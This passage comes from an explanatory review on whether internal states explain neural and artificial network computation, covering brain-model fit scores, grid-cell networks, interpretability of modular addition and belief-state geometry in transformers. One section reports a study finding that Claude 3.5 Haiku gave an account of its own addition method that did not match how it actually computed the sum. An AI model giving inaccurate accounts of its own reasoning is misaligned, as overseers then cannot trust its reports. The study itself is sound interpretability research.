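They then applied the method to Mante and colleagues' recordings and found that signals from the irrelevant feature *were* weaker in both monkeys. When they removed the connections between nodes from their model, much of this weakening disappeared, as in the earlier analysis.

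An experiment on an artificial network suggests why the two analyses differ. A decoder could recover the direction of motion equally well whether or not it was relevant. But when Langdon and Engel stimulated the network along the direction the decoder used, the network's choices hardly changed. The same amount of stimulation along the small circuit's motion direction did change them. The decoder was recovering information that the network hardly used, as Ritchie and colleagues warned can happen.

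Nobody has stimulated the monkeys' neurons in these patterns, so the evidence from them is weaker. Langdon and Engel looked instead at trials where motion and colour favoured opposite choices. If inhibition helps the monkey ignore the wrong feature, it should be weaker when the monkey makes a mistake, and they found that it was. But the eight patterns accounted for only 11% of the variation in one monkey's prefrontal activity and 7% in the other's. Pagan and colleagues also warn that a weaker signal doesn't necessarily have less influence. If the selection vector is (1, 1), an input of (1, 1) changes the total by 2, while the larger input (2, −2) doesn't change it at all.

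The two views are compatible for the artificial networks. Langdon and Engel also found the selection vector in their networks, and concluded that it describes what the inhibitory circuit does near the line attractor. The circuit has nodes and connections, which fits the Sherringtonian view, but its nodes are patterns across a population, which fits the Hopfieldian one. Unlike the line attractor alone, the circuit also predicts how behaviour should change when someone alters a particular set of connections.

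Neither description yet meets the working definition of internally realised structure. Mante and colleagues found their directions by comparing neural activity with the motion, colour, cue and choice, and Langdon and Engel named their nodes after the same four variables. If researchers recorded these neurons while the monkey sat in the dark, they could check whether the activity moved along the known directions, but they would need another method to discover directions that the task did not involve.

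## Artificial networks as models of the brain

The network that Mante and colleagues trained behaved much like the prefrontal cortex of their monkeys, but so did later networks with other mechanisms. This problem matters beyond that experiment because many neuroscientists now train artificial networks, check how well each network's activity predicts recordings from a brain, and treat the best predictor as the best model.

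A *task-driven* network learns to do something the animal can do, such as recognising objects in photographs, without using neural recordings. A *data-driven* network learns to reproduce the recordings.

### How a network gets its score

Most scores come from an *encoding model*, which predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Suppose researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, and find that the best weights for one of the monkey's neurons are 2 for unit A and 4 for unit B. They then test these weights on new pictures.

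| New picture | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted spikes per second | Recorded spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Face | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.8. Its square is 0.64, so the network accounts for 64% of the variation in the neuron's responses to these pictures.

Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Researchers therefore estimate the correlation a perfect model would achieve and divide the tested model's correlation by it. If this ceiling is 0.9, a correlation of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. They repeat this for many neurons and usually report the median.

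In another method, *representational similarity analysis*, researchers measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of pictures, do the same for the network, and compare the results. This doesn't involve matching units to neurons. If a monkey's cortex responds similarly to a dog and a wolf but differently to a car, the network should too.

Similarity analysis and encoding models can both overstate how closely a network matches the brain. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) points out that similarity analysis sometimes fails to distinguish networks with different architectures. In a basic encoding model, a single unit could account for thousands of neurons.

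### The case for networks as mechanisms

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some of these networks are mechanistic models. They accept Kaplan and Craver's demand that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, but think critics look for this correspondence at the wrong level of detail. Their main example is the ventral visual pathway, which monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas including V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), much as a deep convolutional network passes a picture through a series of layers.

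Cao and Yamins require a model to be *runnable*, meaning it takes the kind of input the animal gets and performs the task on new examples. Modellers therefore have to keep a good deal of detail, because a diagram with one box for each brain area couldn't perform a task such as recognising a dog.

They also require the same kind of mapping from a model to a brain as from one animal's brain to another's. A neuron in one monkey's IT usually has no exact counterpart in another's, but a weighted sum of the responses of the other monkey's neurons may predict its response well. If neuroscientists accept weighted sums for comparing two monkeys, they should accept them for comparing a network with a monkey. On this view, the ceiling for a network's score is how well one monkey's brain predicts another's.

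This gives a principled reason to prefer some mappings, which the dispute over causal abstraction lacked. It also excludes some accurate models. For example, a seven-layer network can reproduce how a single cortical neuron responds to its inputs, but its layers don't correspond to parts of the cell. Cao and Yamins admit that nobody has enough data to show that weighted sums are the right mapping between monkeys. They suspect weighted sums are too loose for IT, because such sums can change the proportion of cells that prefer faces.

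Their best evidence comes from networks that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Late layers best predicted activity in IT, intermediate layers in V4, and early layers in V1, although nobody had trained the networks on neural data. The correlation for IT was about 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between monkeys. Cao and Yamins put the corrected score at 0.93, or 87% of the variation. Dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives about 0.88, or 77%. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but both are high.

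Doerig and colleagues defend the general approach of modelling brains with artificial networks, rather than any particular network. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described a research programme as a core of assumptions that researchers don't test directly and a belt of hypotheses that they do. Their core assumption is that artificial networks are the best way to model how brains compute. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network misidentify an object that people still recognise easily. Doerig and colleagues think this counts against that network and suggests what the next one needs. They would give up the core assumption only if the programme stopped producing new insights and successful predictions.

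That is a sensible way to judge a field, but it can't show whether a particular network explains a particular function. Being good at a task evidently doesn't make a network work like a brain either. Doerig and colleagues report that better performance on engineering tasks no longer brings better predictions of neural activity, and that agreement with the brain has fallen when the comparison takes the order of brain areas into account.

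### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network directly on recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice, which watched videos while standing or walking on a treadmill. One part of the network estimates what the mouse can see from the position of its eyes, and another accounts for its running and pupil size. A large core then processes the video, and a readout predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the core's outputs.

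The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the smaller parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the median corrected correlation passed 0.65. A model trained from scratch on one mouse reached that level only with more than an hour of recordings. At 0.65, a model accounts for about 42% of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

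The model also predicted responses to still images, moving dots, flashing dots and other patterns, although the team had trained it only on natural videos, so it can't merely have memorised those videos. It also reproduced the tuning of individual neurons. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning to the angle of an edge, the preferred angle in the model was typically within 4 degrees of the one in the mouse.

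The model also contained information about anatomy. Each neuron's readout has 512 weights, which Wang and colleagues call its "functional barcode". They computed these barcodes for a mouse in MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in the visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. A simple classifier given only a neuron's barcode could identify which of four visual areas the neuron came from with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%), and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%). In a related study, the barcodes helped predict which neurons were connected, even after accounting for how close their branches were.

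These results show that neurons with different shapes and connections respond differently to videos, and the barcodes summarise those responses well. They don't show that the network processes videos as the cortex does. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) similarly conclude that the match with anatomy does not reveal how the cortex's circuits compute.

The model probably fails Cao and Yamins' test, which requires a model's organisation to correspond to the brain's. In a mouse, V1 sends signals to higher visual areas, so silencing V1 should change their activity. In the model, neurons in V1 and in the higher areas all have readouts from the same core, so deleting every V1 neuron would leave the predictions for the other areas unchanged.

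The model is still just as useful, because researchers can test any number of new videos on it long after the mouse has died and then check the most interesting predictions in other mice.

### Where grid cells come from

A task-driven network might explain more, because it could show why a brain has the cells it has. In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed units like grid cells. Grid cells seemed to arise naturally in anything that learns this task. Barack and Krakauer relied on such results to defend the Hopfieldian view.

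Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated box 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to track it to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though the team counted a network as a possible success if just one unit passed the test for grid cells.

The result depended on how the networks had to report their position. Networks that reported it as a pair of coordinates developed no grid cells, and neither did networks whose outputs imitated simple place cells, with each output most active at its own spot and fading smoothly with distance. Grid-like units appeared only when each output also had to be suppressed in a ring around its spot, and usually only when that ring had one particular mathematical form.

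Theorists already knew why such a ring might matter from attractor models of grid cells, in which short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition make activity settle into regularly spaced bumps. Without the inhibition, the strongest pattern is uniform activity. A network's target outputs can have a similar effect to these connections during training, so by choosing these targets, the programmers had in effect built in the regular spacing. The width of the target spots also determined the spacing of the grid.

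Real place cells have no ring of suppression, and their firing fields vary in size and number. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets this variety but kept the ring, the networks tracked position just as well but no longer developed grid cells. Almost all the networks that developed grids had only one spacing, whereas real animals have several modules with different spacings.

Choosing the targets can be part of stating a hypothesis, and it is worth knowing which targets produce grids, but the hypothesis is then about path integration *with those targets*. One series of papers described a formula for the targets that differed from the one in its code, and the published formula didn't produce grids. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) continued the dispute and concludes that biological grid cells probably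 have a different origin from those in trained networks.

These results show that the task alone doesn't determine the solution, but real grid cells may still be for path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that grid cells also require other constraints, such as the ability to represent a very large number of places and correct errors. They consider attractor models a better standard, because those models predicted that relations between grid cells would persist across changes of environment and during sleep. Two of them, Khona and Fiete, are not neutral because they have argued for attractor models themselves, but recordings did confirm the prediction.

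The grid-cell networks also cast doubt on scores for predicting neural activity. Another group had reported that such networks predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex nearly as well as activity in other mice does. Cao and Yamins propose this animal-to-animal accuracy as the ceiling, yet the networks have unrealistic training targets and a single grid spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the networks score well because their units produce many different patterns, and a weighted sum of more varied patterns can match more kinds of neuron. In their data, networks with more varied activity did score higher. They call this preliminary, but two other groups found the same relation in monkey vision and human hearing.

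### The wrong mechanism from a few neurons

A programmer who trains a network on recordings doesn't have to guess what the brain is trying to do, but experimenters can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most circuits. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated networks instead of brains, so that they knew the correct mechanism.

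Two artificial networks can add up a signal over time in different ways. One is a line attractor, like those in Mante and colleagues' network. The other is a chain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next. Each pattern also feeds into the final one, which adds up whatever is still travelling down the chain. The chain loses a signal once it reaches the end, and no pattern in it can sustain itself.

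The team then fitted a standard model to 5% of the neurons in each network. Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity very well and looked like line attractors. In each, the slowest pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, although in the real chain all patterns decay at the same rate.

A simpler chain driven by random noise shows where the mistake comes from. Suppose it has 1,000 cells and you record the last 25. The first recorded cell gets its signal from an unrecorded one. Each cell smooths the signal it passes on, so activity this far along the chain changes slowly, and a cell's current activity predicts its activity a moment later well. The fitted model has no hidden cell to supply the signal, so it fits the data best when the first recorded cell excites itself. Qian and colleagues proved that as the chain gets longer, this imaginary self-excitation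 approaches the exact strength that would sustain activity indefinitely, which turns the fitted model into a line attractor.

The method correctly identified the real line attractor, so its errors are mainly false detections of line attractors. Finding a line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the brain has one. Researchers have used such fits to propose line attractors for aggression in mice, among other things. The usual preference for simple models adds to the problem, because a model with few dimensions cannot represent a long chain. Other fitting methods, including one that Shai helped to develop, also produced false attractors or cycles in more realistic simulated networks.

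Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recording a few neurons could be enough to make the rest of a simulated network match the recorded one, but their simulations started with the correct wiring. When the wiring is unknown, the surest way to tell a line attractor from a chain is to disturb the activity. A disturbance along a line attractor should last, while one in the chain should disappear when it reaches the end. Qian and colleagues don't yet know how precisely experimenters would have to target such a disturbance in a real brain.

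### Predicting orbits without gravity

More data won't necessarily reveal a mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

To find out whether it had learned Newton's laws, the team trained it further on examples of the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law,

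*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them, so doubling the distance should reduce the force to a quarter. The team then searched for the formula that best described the network's own predictions. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

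The task may not have required the network to learn much about force. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so something like Kepler's ellipses, which describe the shape of an orbit without explaining it, would have predicted the positions well. This makes the result weaker evidence about what transformers can learn but a closer parallel to neuroscience, because an animal doing one task in a laboratory may also produce activity that a model can predict without capturing the real mechanism.

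Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves right. It seemed to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. In Moore's terms, it had merged states too early, because such boards can allow different moves later in the game.

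McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the general argument that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships within the available data. A good score is therefore not a sufficient basis for choosing between them.

### From prediction to explanation

One way to choose is to change the conditions. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might use headaches to predict which patients will improve. But treating the headache with a painkiller won't bring the Parkinson's symptoms back, because the relief comes from dopamine.

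Serre and Pavlick give the example of Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts new participants' choices better than traditional models do. Critics found that it sometimes does so even without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices. A person who hadn't been told the task couldn't solve it that way, so in these cases Centaur must be using a different process from the one people use to choose.

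Another view is that an explanation has to be short. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and the ring attractor give us understanding because they compress many observations into something a person can think through. A network with millions of weights may predict as well and still leave us understanding neither the brain nor the model. The essay accepts that accurate predictions could lead to better treatments without this kind of understanding. Its claim that a model of accumulating evidence ended up explaining the ramps in LIP is less careful, because those ramps remain disputed.

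Cao and Yamins doubt that a short account always exists. They think evolution and learning may produce systems in which no simple algorithm links the neurons to the behaviour. This could be true of recognising objects, which may depend on thousands of visual features that have no names. It isn't true of the fly's compass, so researchers will have to check each function separately. Failing to find a short account of a network would also be poor evidence that none exists.

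Researchers can look for such an account by experimenting on the network as they would on a laboratory animal. Doerig and colleagues point out that researchers can record every unit, remove any connection and repeat an experiment as often as they like. But the number of possible combinations of parts to silence doubles with each added part, and reaches about 10¹⁵ with only 50 parts. The Transmitter also warns that an intervention can tie a function to the wrong part of a network. Findings from these experiments initially describe only the network, and may not hold for the brain.

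To show that a mechanism found in an artificial network also exists in the brain, researchers have to specify which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the brain, then disturb both and compare the effects. Networks can already help researchers design pictures that strongly excite a chosen neuron, which is a harder test than predicting old recordings. But this test changes only what the animal sees, so two networks with different internal mechanisms could both pass it.

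Researchers could build several networks of the mouse's visual cortex, with separate parts for V1 and the higher areas, that differ in what V1 sends to the higher areas. They would keep the networks that predicted ordinary recordings equally well, use each one to predict activity in the higher areas when V1 is silenced, and then silence V1 in a mouse. If only one network predicted the result correctly, and researchers could say what its V1 contributed, they would have the beginnings of an explanation. The fly network of Lappalainen and colleagues is closer to this point because its cell types and connections come from a real fly, so researchers can silence the same cell type in the model and the animal.

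## Explaining artificial networks from their internal states

An artificial network ought to be much easier to explain than a brain, because researchers can record and change every part of it. If internal states can explain what a system does, they should explain what an artificial network does. The clearest successes come from small networks that learned a single task.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the numbers start again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began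 to get the rest right too.

The team worked out how. The network gives each number an angle, as a clock does, and stores the angle's cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine of the sum of these angles is (0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. The point with those coordinates is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

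The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point, so the right answer scores 1. But the circle holds 113 numbers, so the next number is only about 3° away and scores 0.998. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If the five scores are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the next number about −2.

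Nanda and colleagues also tested this account by changing the network. They described 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with formulas made of sines and cosines, then replaced the units' activity with the output of the formulas, and the network remained as accurate as before. Keeping only ten directions of activity in that layer, a cosine and a sine for each circle, halved the network's error. Removing those ten made it do worse than guessing. One could easily write a program from this account, which Marr complained nobody could do from the discovery of hand cells.

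The internal account also revealed progress that the network's answers did not show. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, the network still performed poorly on new sums, but the part of its output that came from the five circles was improving. The sudden success came later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

### One method or two

The identities require the network to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, but most parts of a network only add up weighted inputs. A transformer can multiply using *attention*, the part that controls how much information each position in a sequence takes from earlier positions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held the attention in a network constant so that the network couldn't use it to multiply. The network still learned to add, this time with 59 numbers.

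The network's method is called the Pizza, and the earlier one is called the Clock. The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 1 is at 15°, and the midpoint between 5 and 8 is at 195°, on the other side of the centre. Both pairs add up to 1 on a clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to identify that line to get the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for these failures by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

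A standard network and a Pizza network can both answer every sum correctly, but Zhong and colleagues found that they differed in how strongly they favoured the right answer. In the Pizza network, the right answer scored lower when the two numbers were nearly opposite each other on a circle. When the team kept only one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

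In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. They examined a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, looking at all the units for one circle together. In both networks, the activity formed a disc, the shape you get by averaging points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The two designs also gave nearly the same results across hundreds of newly trained networks, although the small differences were statistically reliable. Another design, which keeps the two numbers apart at first, produced a torus, which can be flattened into the disc. Part of their evidence comes from the growing-balls method that researchers used on the mouse's ring and the rat's grid cells.

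Several of the same researchers had already proposed that all these networks use a method similar to a theorem about remainders (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*). Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Similarly, each circle in a network gives some possible answers more weight than others, and the right answer is the one that gets high weight from all the circles.

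This casts doubt on Nanda and colleagues' account of how two angles become one, but not on their evidence that their network relies on five circles. Whether the networks share a method also depends on how much detail a method includes. "Each circle narrows down the answer" is true of all of them, but to write a working program from that description, you would still have to decide how to combine the two numbers.

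The circles also occur outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in a recurrent network and shows, by changing the network's connections, that the network needs them to add accurately.

Multiplication on a clock face seemed to be a harder case, because networks that learned it appeared to use every possible circle at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. With seven numbers, for example, you can write everything except 0 as a power of 3:

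| Power of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, starting again after 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, you can write each number as a power of 3 and add the exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is the second power of 3 and 6 is the third, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When researchers order the numbers by their exponents, the network's internal states form only a few circles, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. This structure was there before the numbers were reordered, so researchers should be careful about concluding that a network, or a brain, has no simple mechanism because they can't see one.

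### How a language model adds

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, traced how its features influenced one another, and checked their findings by intervening on the original model.

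The model used parallel routes. One estimated the answer's approximate size, and another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it should end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got this answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

The model presumably learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do them in whatever way improved its predictions, so its explanation of a sum need not match how it did the sum. The same may be true of people. Someone who has just imagined an elephant may be able to tell you a lot about the elephant but very little about how they imagined it.

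This finding applies to sums that the model does without writing out the steps. If it writes out the carrying step before it answers, it may use that step. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so successes like this one are not typical. Still, the result is a reason for caution about taking the schoolbook method as a starting hypothesis, as researchers did when they looked for a carried 1 in Llama 3.1-8B.

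### Belief states

In all these cases, researchers worked backwards from a trained network. Since the 2022 essay, Shai has tried to predict the internal structure first. Shai and colleagues start by asking what any system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. Their answer comes from computational mechanics, a theory researchers first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

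They assume that a *hidden Markov model* produces the sequence. At each step, this process emits a symbol and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer can't see the states and has to work out from the symbols which one the process is probably in.

Suppose a process has two hidden states, X and Y, and emits one of two symbols, A or B, at each step. It emits A with probability 0.8 in state X and 0.2 in state Y. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who knows all this but hasn't seen any symbols should give each state a probability of 0.5.

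The first symbol is A. The observer multiplies the probability of each state by the probability that this state emits A, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for X and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Y. Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives 0.8 and 0.2. But the process may have changed state since it emitted the A, so the probability that it is now in X is

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74,

and the probability that it is in Y is 0.26. These two numbers are the observer's new belief state. The same procedure applies to every later symbol.

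| Symbols so far | Probability of X | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| A, A | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| A, B | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| B, A | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| B, B | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Shai and colleagues do both steps at once:

*new belief* = *bT*ₓ / (sum of the entries of *bT*ₓ).

Here *b* is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and *T*ₓ is a table in which each entry gives the probability that a process in one state will emit the symbol *x* and move to another. For the symbol A in this example, *bT*ₓ is (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the total, 0.5, again gives 0.74 and 0.26.

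The process has only two states, but an observer needs many more to predict it well, because different histories lead to different beliefs. Histories can share a state only if they lead to the same predictions about everything that might follow, much as in Moore's smallest machine.

### A fractal in the activity

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line between certainty about X and certainty about Y. With three hidden states, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three.

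Shai and colleagues used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state has its own symbol, which appears 85% of the time. Seeing a symbol moves the observer's belief towards one corner of the triangle of possible beliefs. Applying that update to every point in the triangle produces a smaller, distorted triangle. The three symbols give three such triangles, seeing a second symbol gives three smaller ones inside each of those, and so on. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

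The team trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3. The transformer received no information about the hidden states. At each position, its *residual stream* held 64 numbers, which each layer read and added to. For every possible sequence of up to ten symbols, the team calculated the belief an ideal observer would have and recorded the 64 numbers at the final layer. They then looked for the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the three probabilities in the observer's belief. When they plotted the results, they saw the fractal.

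Two checks tested whether the fit, with 64 numbers to choose from, could produce almost any picture. When the team shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the same method put every point near the centre of the triangle. Weights fitted to 20% of the data still produced the fractal from the other 80%. The pattern also emerged gradually during training and matched the theory more closely as the network's predictions improved, so it wasn't just a result of how the network was built.

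A simpler explanation is that the network stores only the probabilities for the next symbol. To test this, the team used a process that emits two random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by a third that is the "exclusive or" of those two. The first digit doesn't change the probabilities for the second, but an observer has to remember it to predict the third. A system that stored only next-symbol probabilities would lose this information.

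The team found these belief states in the network, but only by fitting the residual streams of all the layers together, because no single layer contained the whole pattern. The finding supports the idea that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. But it is harder to interpret because no part of the network reads all the layers at once.

These experiments come close to what Shai asked for in 2022. The predicted structure doesn't depend on which units a network has, so researchers can look for it in any system that learns to predict, and another researcher has since found it in recurrent networks. The structure isn't inevitable, though, because someone built a transformer by hand that predicts the "exclusive or" process perfectly without representing the beliefs in a form that weighted sums can recover.

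The experiments don't cover the case of the person in the dark room, though, because the network's activity changes only when another symbol arrives. An ideal observer who stopped receiving symbols would still have to update, since the hidden state might keep changing. In the two-state example, the probability of X would fall from 0.74 to 0.69, then to 0.65, eventually approaching 0.5. A brain might do something like this when the eyes are closed, but showing that would require separate evidence.

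### How attention builds the pattern

Each belief update depends on the previous belief, so an ideal observer must process symbols one at a time, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a one-layer transformer updates beliefs under this constraint.

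They found that attention treats each symbol as a separate piece of evidence. Each of the three Mess3 symbols contributes an arrow that points to one corner of the triangle. Attention adds the arrows, giving less weight to older symbols. In one network, each step back in time multiplied the weight by 0.55, as the theory predicts from how quickly that version of the process changes state.

You can do the same with the two-state example. An A that has just arrived raises the probability of X by 0.24, from 0.5 to 0.74. An A that arrived one step earlier should by itself now raise it by 0.19, and one that arrived two steps earlier by 0.15.

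| Symbols so far | Correct probability of X | Adding up separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A, B | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| A, A | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| A, A, A | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The sum is fairly accurate when the symbols disagree but too extreme when they agree, and after three As it falls outside the range from 0 to 1, so it can't be a probability. In Piotrowski and colleagues' network, the activity just after attention formed a fractal too, but not the correct one. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, turned it into the correct pattern.

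This is closer to a mechanism than the original result because it describes what two parts of the network do and in what order. The theory's predictions of the arrows and the attention weights also closely matched the trained network. The researchers could compare the theory with the components that produce the activity, whereas in a brain, a match between predicted and recorded activity might only be a correlation.

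### Many things to predict at once

Real text depends on many hidden things, such as the topic, the grammar of the sentence and who is speaking. As their number grows, it soon becomes impossible to keep a probability for every combination of them. Three independent copies of Mess3 have 27 combined states, so a joint belief about them takes 26 numbers (the last follows because the probabilities sum to one). A separate belief about each copy takes two numbers, or six in total. For ten copies, the joint belief takes 59,048 numbers and the separate beliefs take 20.

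In 2026, Shai and other colleagues reported that transformers trained on such combinations tend to keep the beliefs separate, each in its own set of directions. This makes predictions slightly worse if the parts affect each other, though not if they are independent. Even when the parts did affect each other, the networks tended to separate the beliefs early in training.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find such separate beliefs without knowing in advance what they were about. The first test used a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once. Each of the 432 symbols in its training data combined one output from each process. The method found a group of features for each process, and these groups accounted for an average of 61% of the variation in the correct beliefs (range 31% to 89%).

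Levinson then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model trained on ordinary text. The method starts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384. The method then groups features that point in related directions and checks whether their combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Levinson found 13 promising groups. Three random groups of features also passed the screening and served as a comparison.

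A triangle alone doesn't show that the model has a belief, because three unrelated features could also form three corners. If position within the triangle represents a mixture of possibilities, it should predict the model's next word better than any single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random groups did. Levinson treats this contrast as the main result, but three random groups are too few to make it strong evidence. If five of the 16 groups passed by luck, there would be a 29% chance that all three random groups failed.

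In a second test, Levinson pushed the activity towards one corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's label. The best group scored 0.419, but one random group reached 0.358. Only the best group had also passed the prediction test. Its corners seemed to stand for the third person ("she", "they"), the first person ("I") and the second person ("you").

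Even this case is doubtful. The judge could rarely recognise second-person text even when nobody had changed the activity, and the successful pushes were between the first and third person. The group also failed the prediction test in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture should matter most. The shape therefore looks more like a line between two corners than a triangle, and Levinson had excluded two-cornered shapes from the search because they are no different from an ordinary feature. Levinson, whose work Simplex supported, calls the evidence preliminary and says it doesn't confirm that Gemma tracks beliefs.

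### Testing the geometry

The search in Gemma was difficult largely because nobody knows what hidden process produces English. In the Mess3 experiment, Shai and colleagues could label every sequence with the correct belief because they had written the process themselves. The fractal therefore doesn't fully meet the working definition of internally realised structure. It needs no labels for what a network is currently seeing or doing, but the original method of finding it needs labels calculated from the inputs and the known process. For ordinary text, a complete belief state would also have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it in a way the theory doesn't yet specify.

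The linear fit also can't show that the beliefs affect what the network does, because it is a form of decoding. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network uses these states to carry out Bayesian updates, the kind of calculation in the two-state example.

An intervention could test this. Suppose a network trained on the two-state process has just received A, A, and researchers change its activity to the state that represents the belief after A, B. The probability it assigns to A as the next symbol should fall from 0.70 to 0.46. If the next input is A, the network's following prediction should also match the changed belief, updated for that A.

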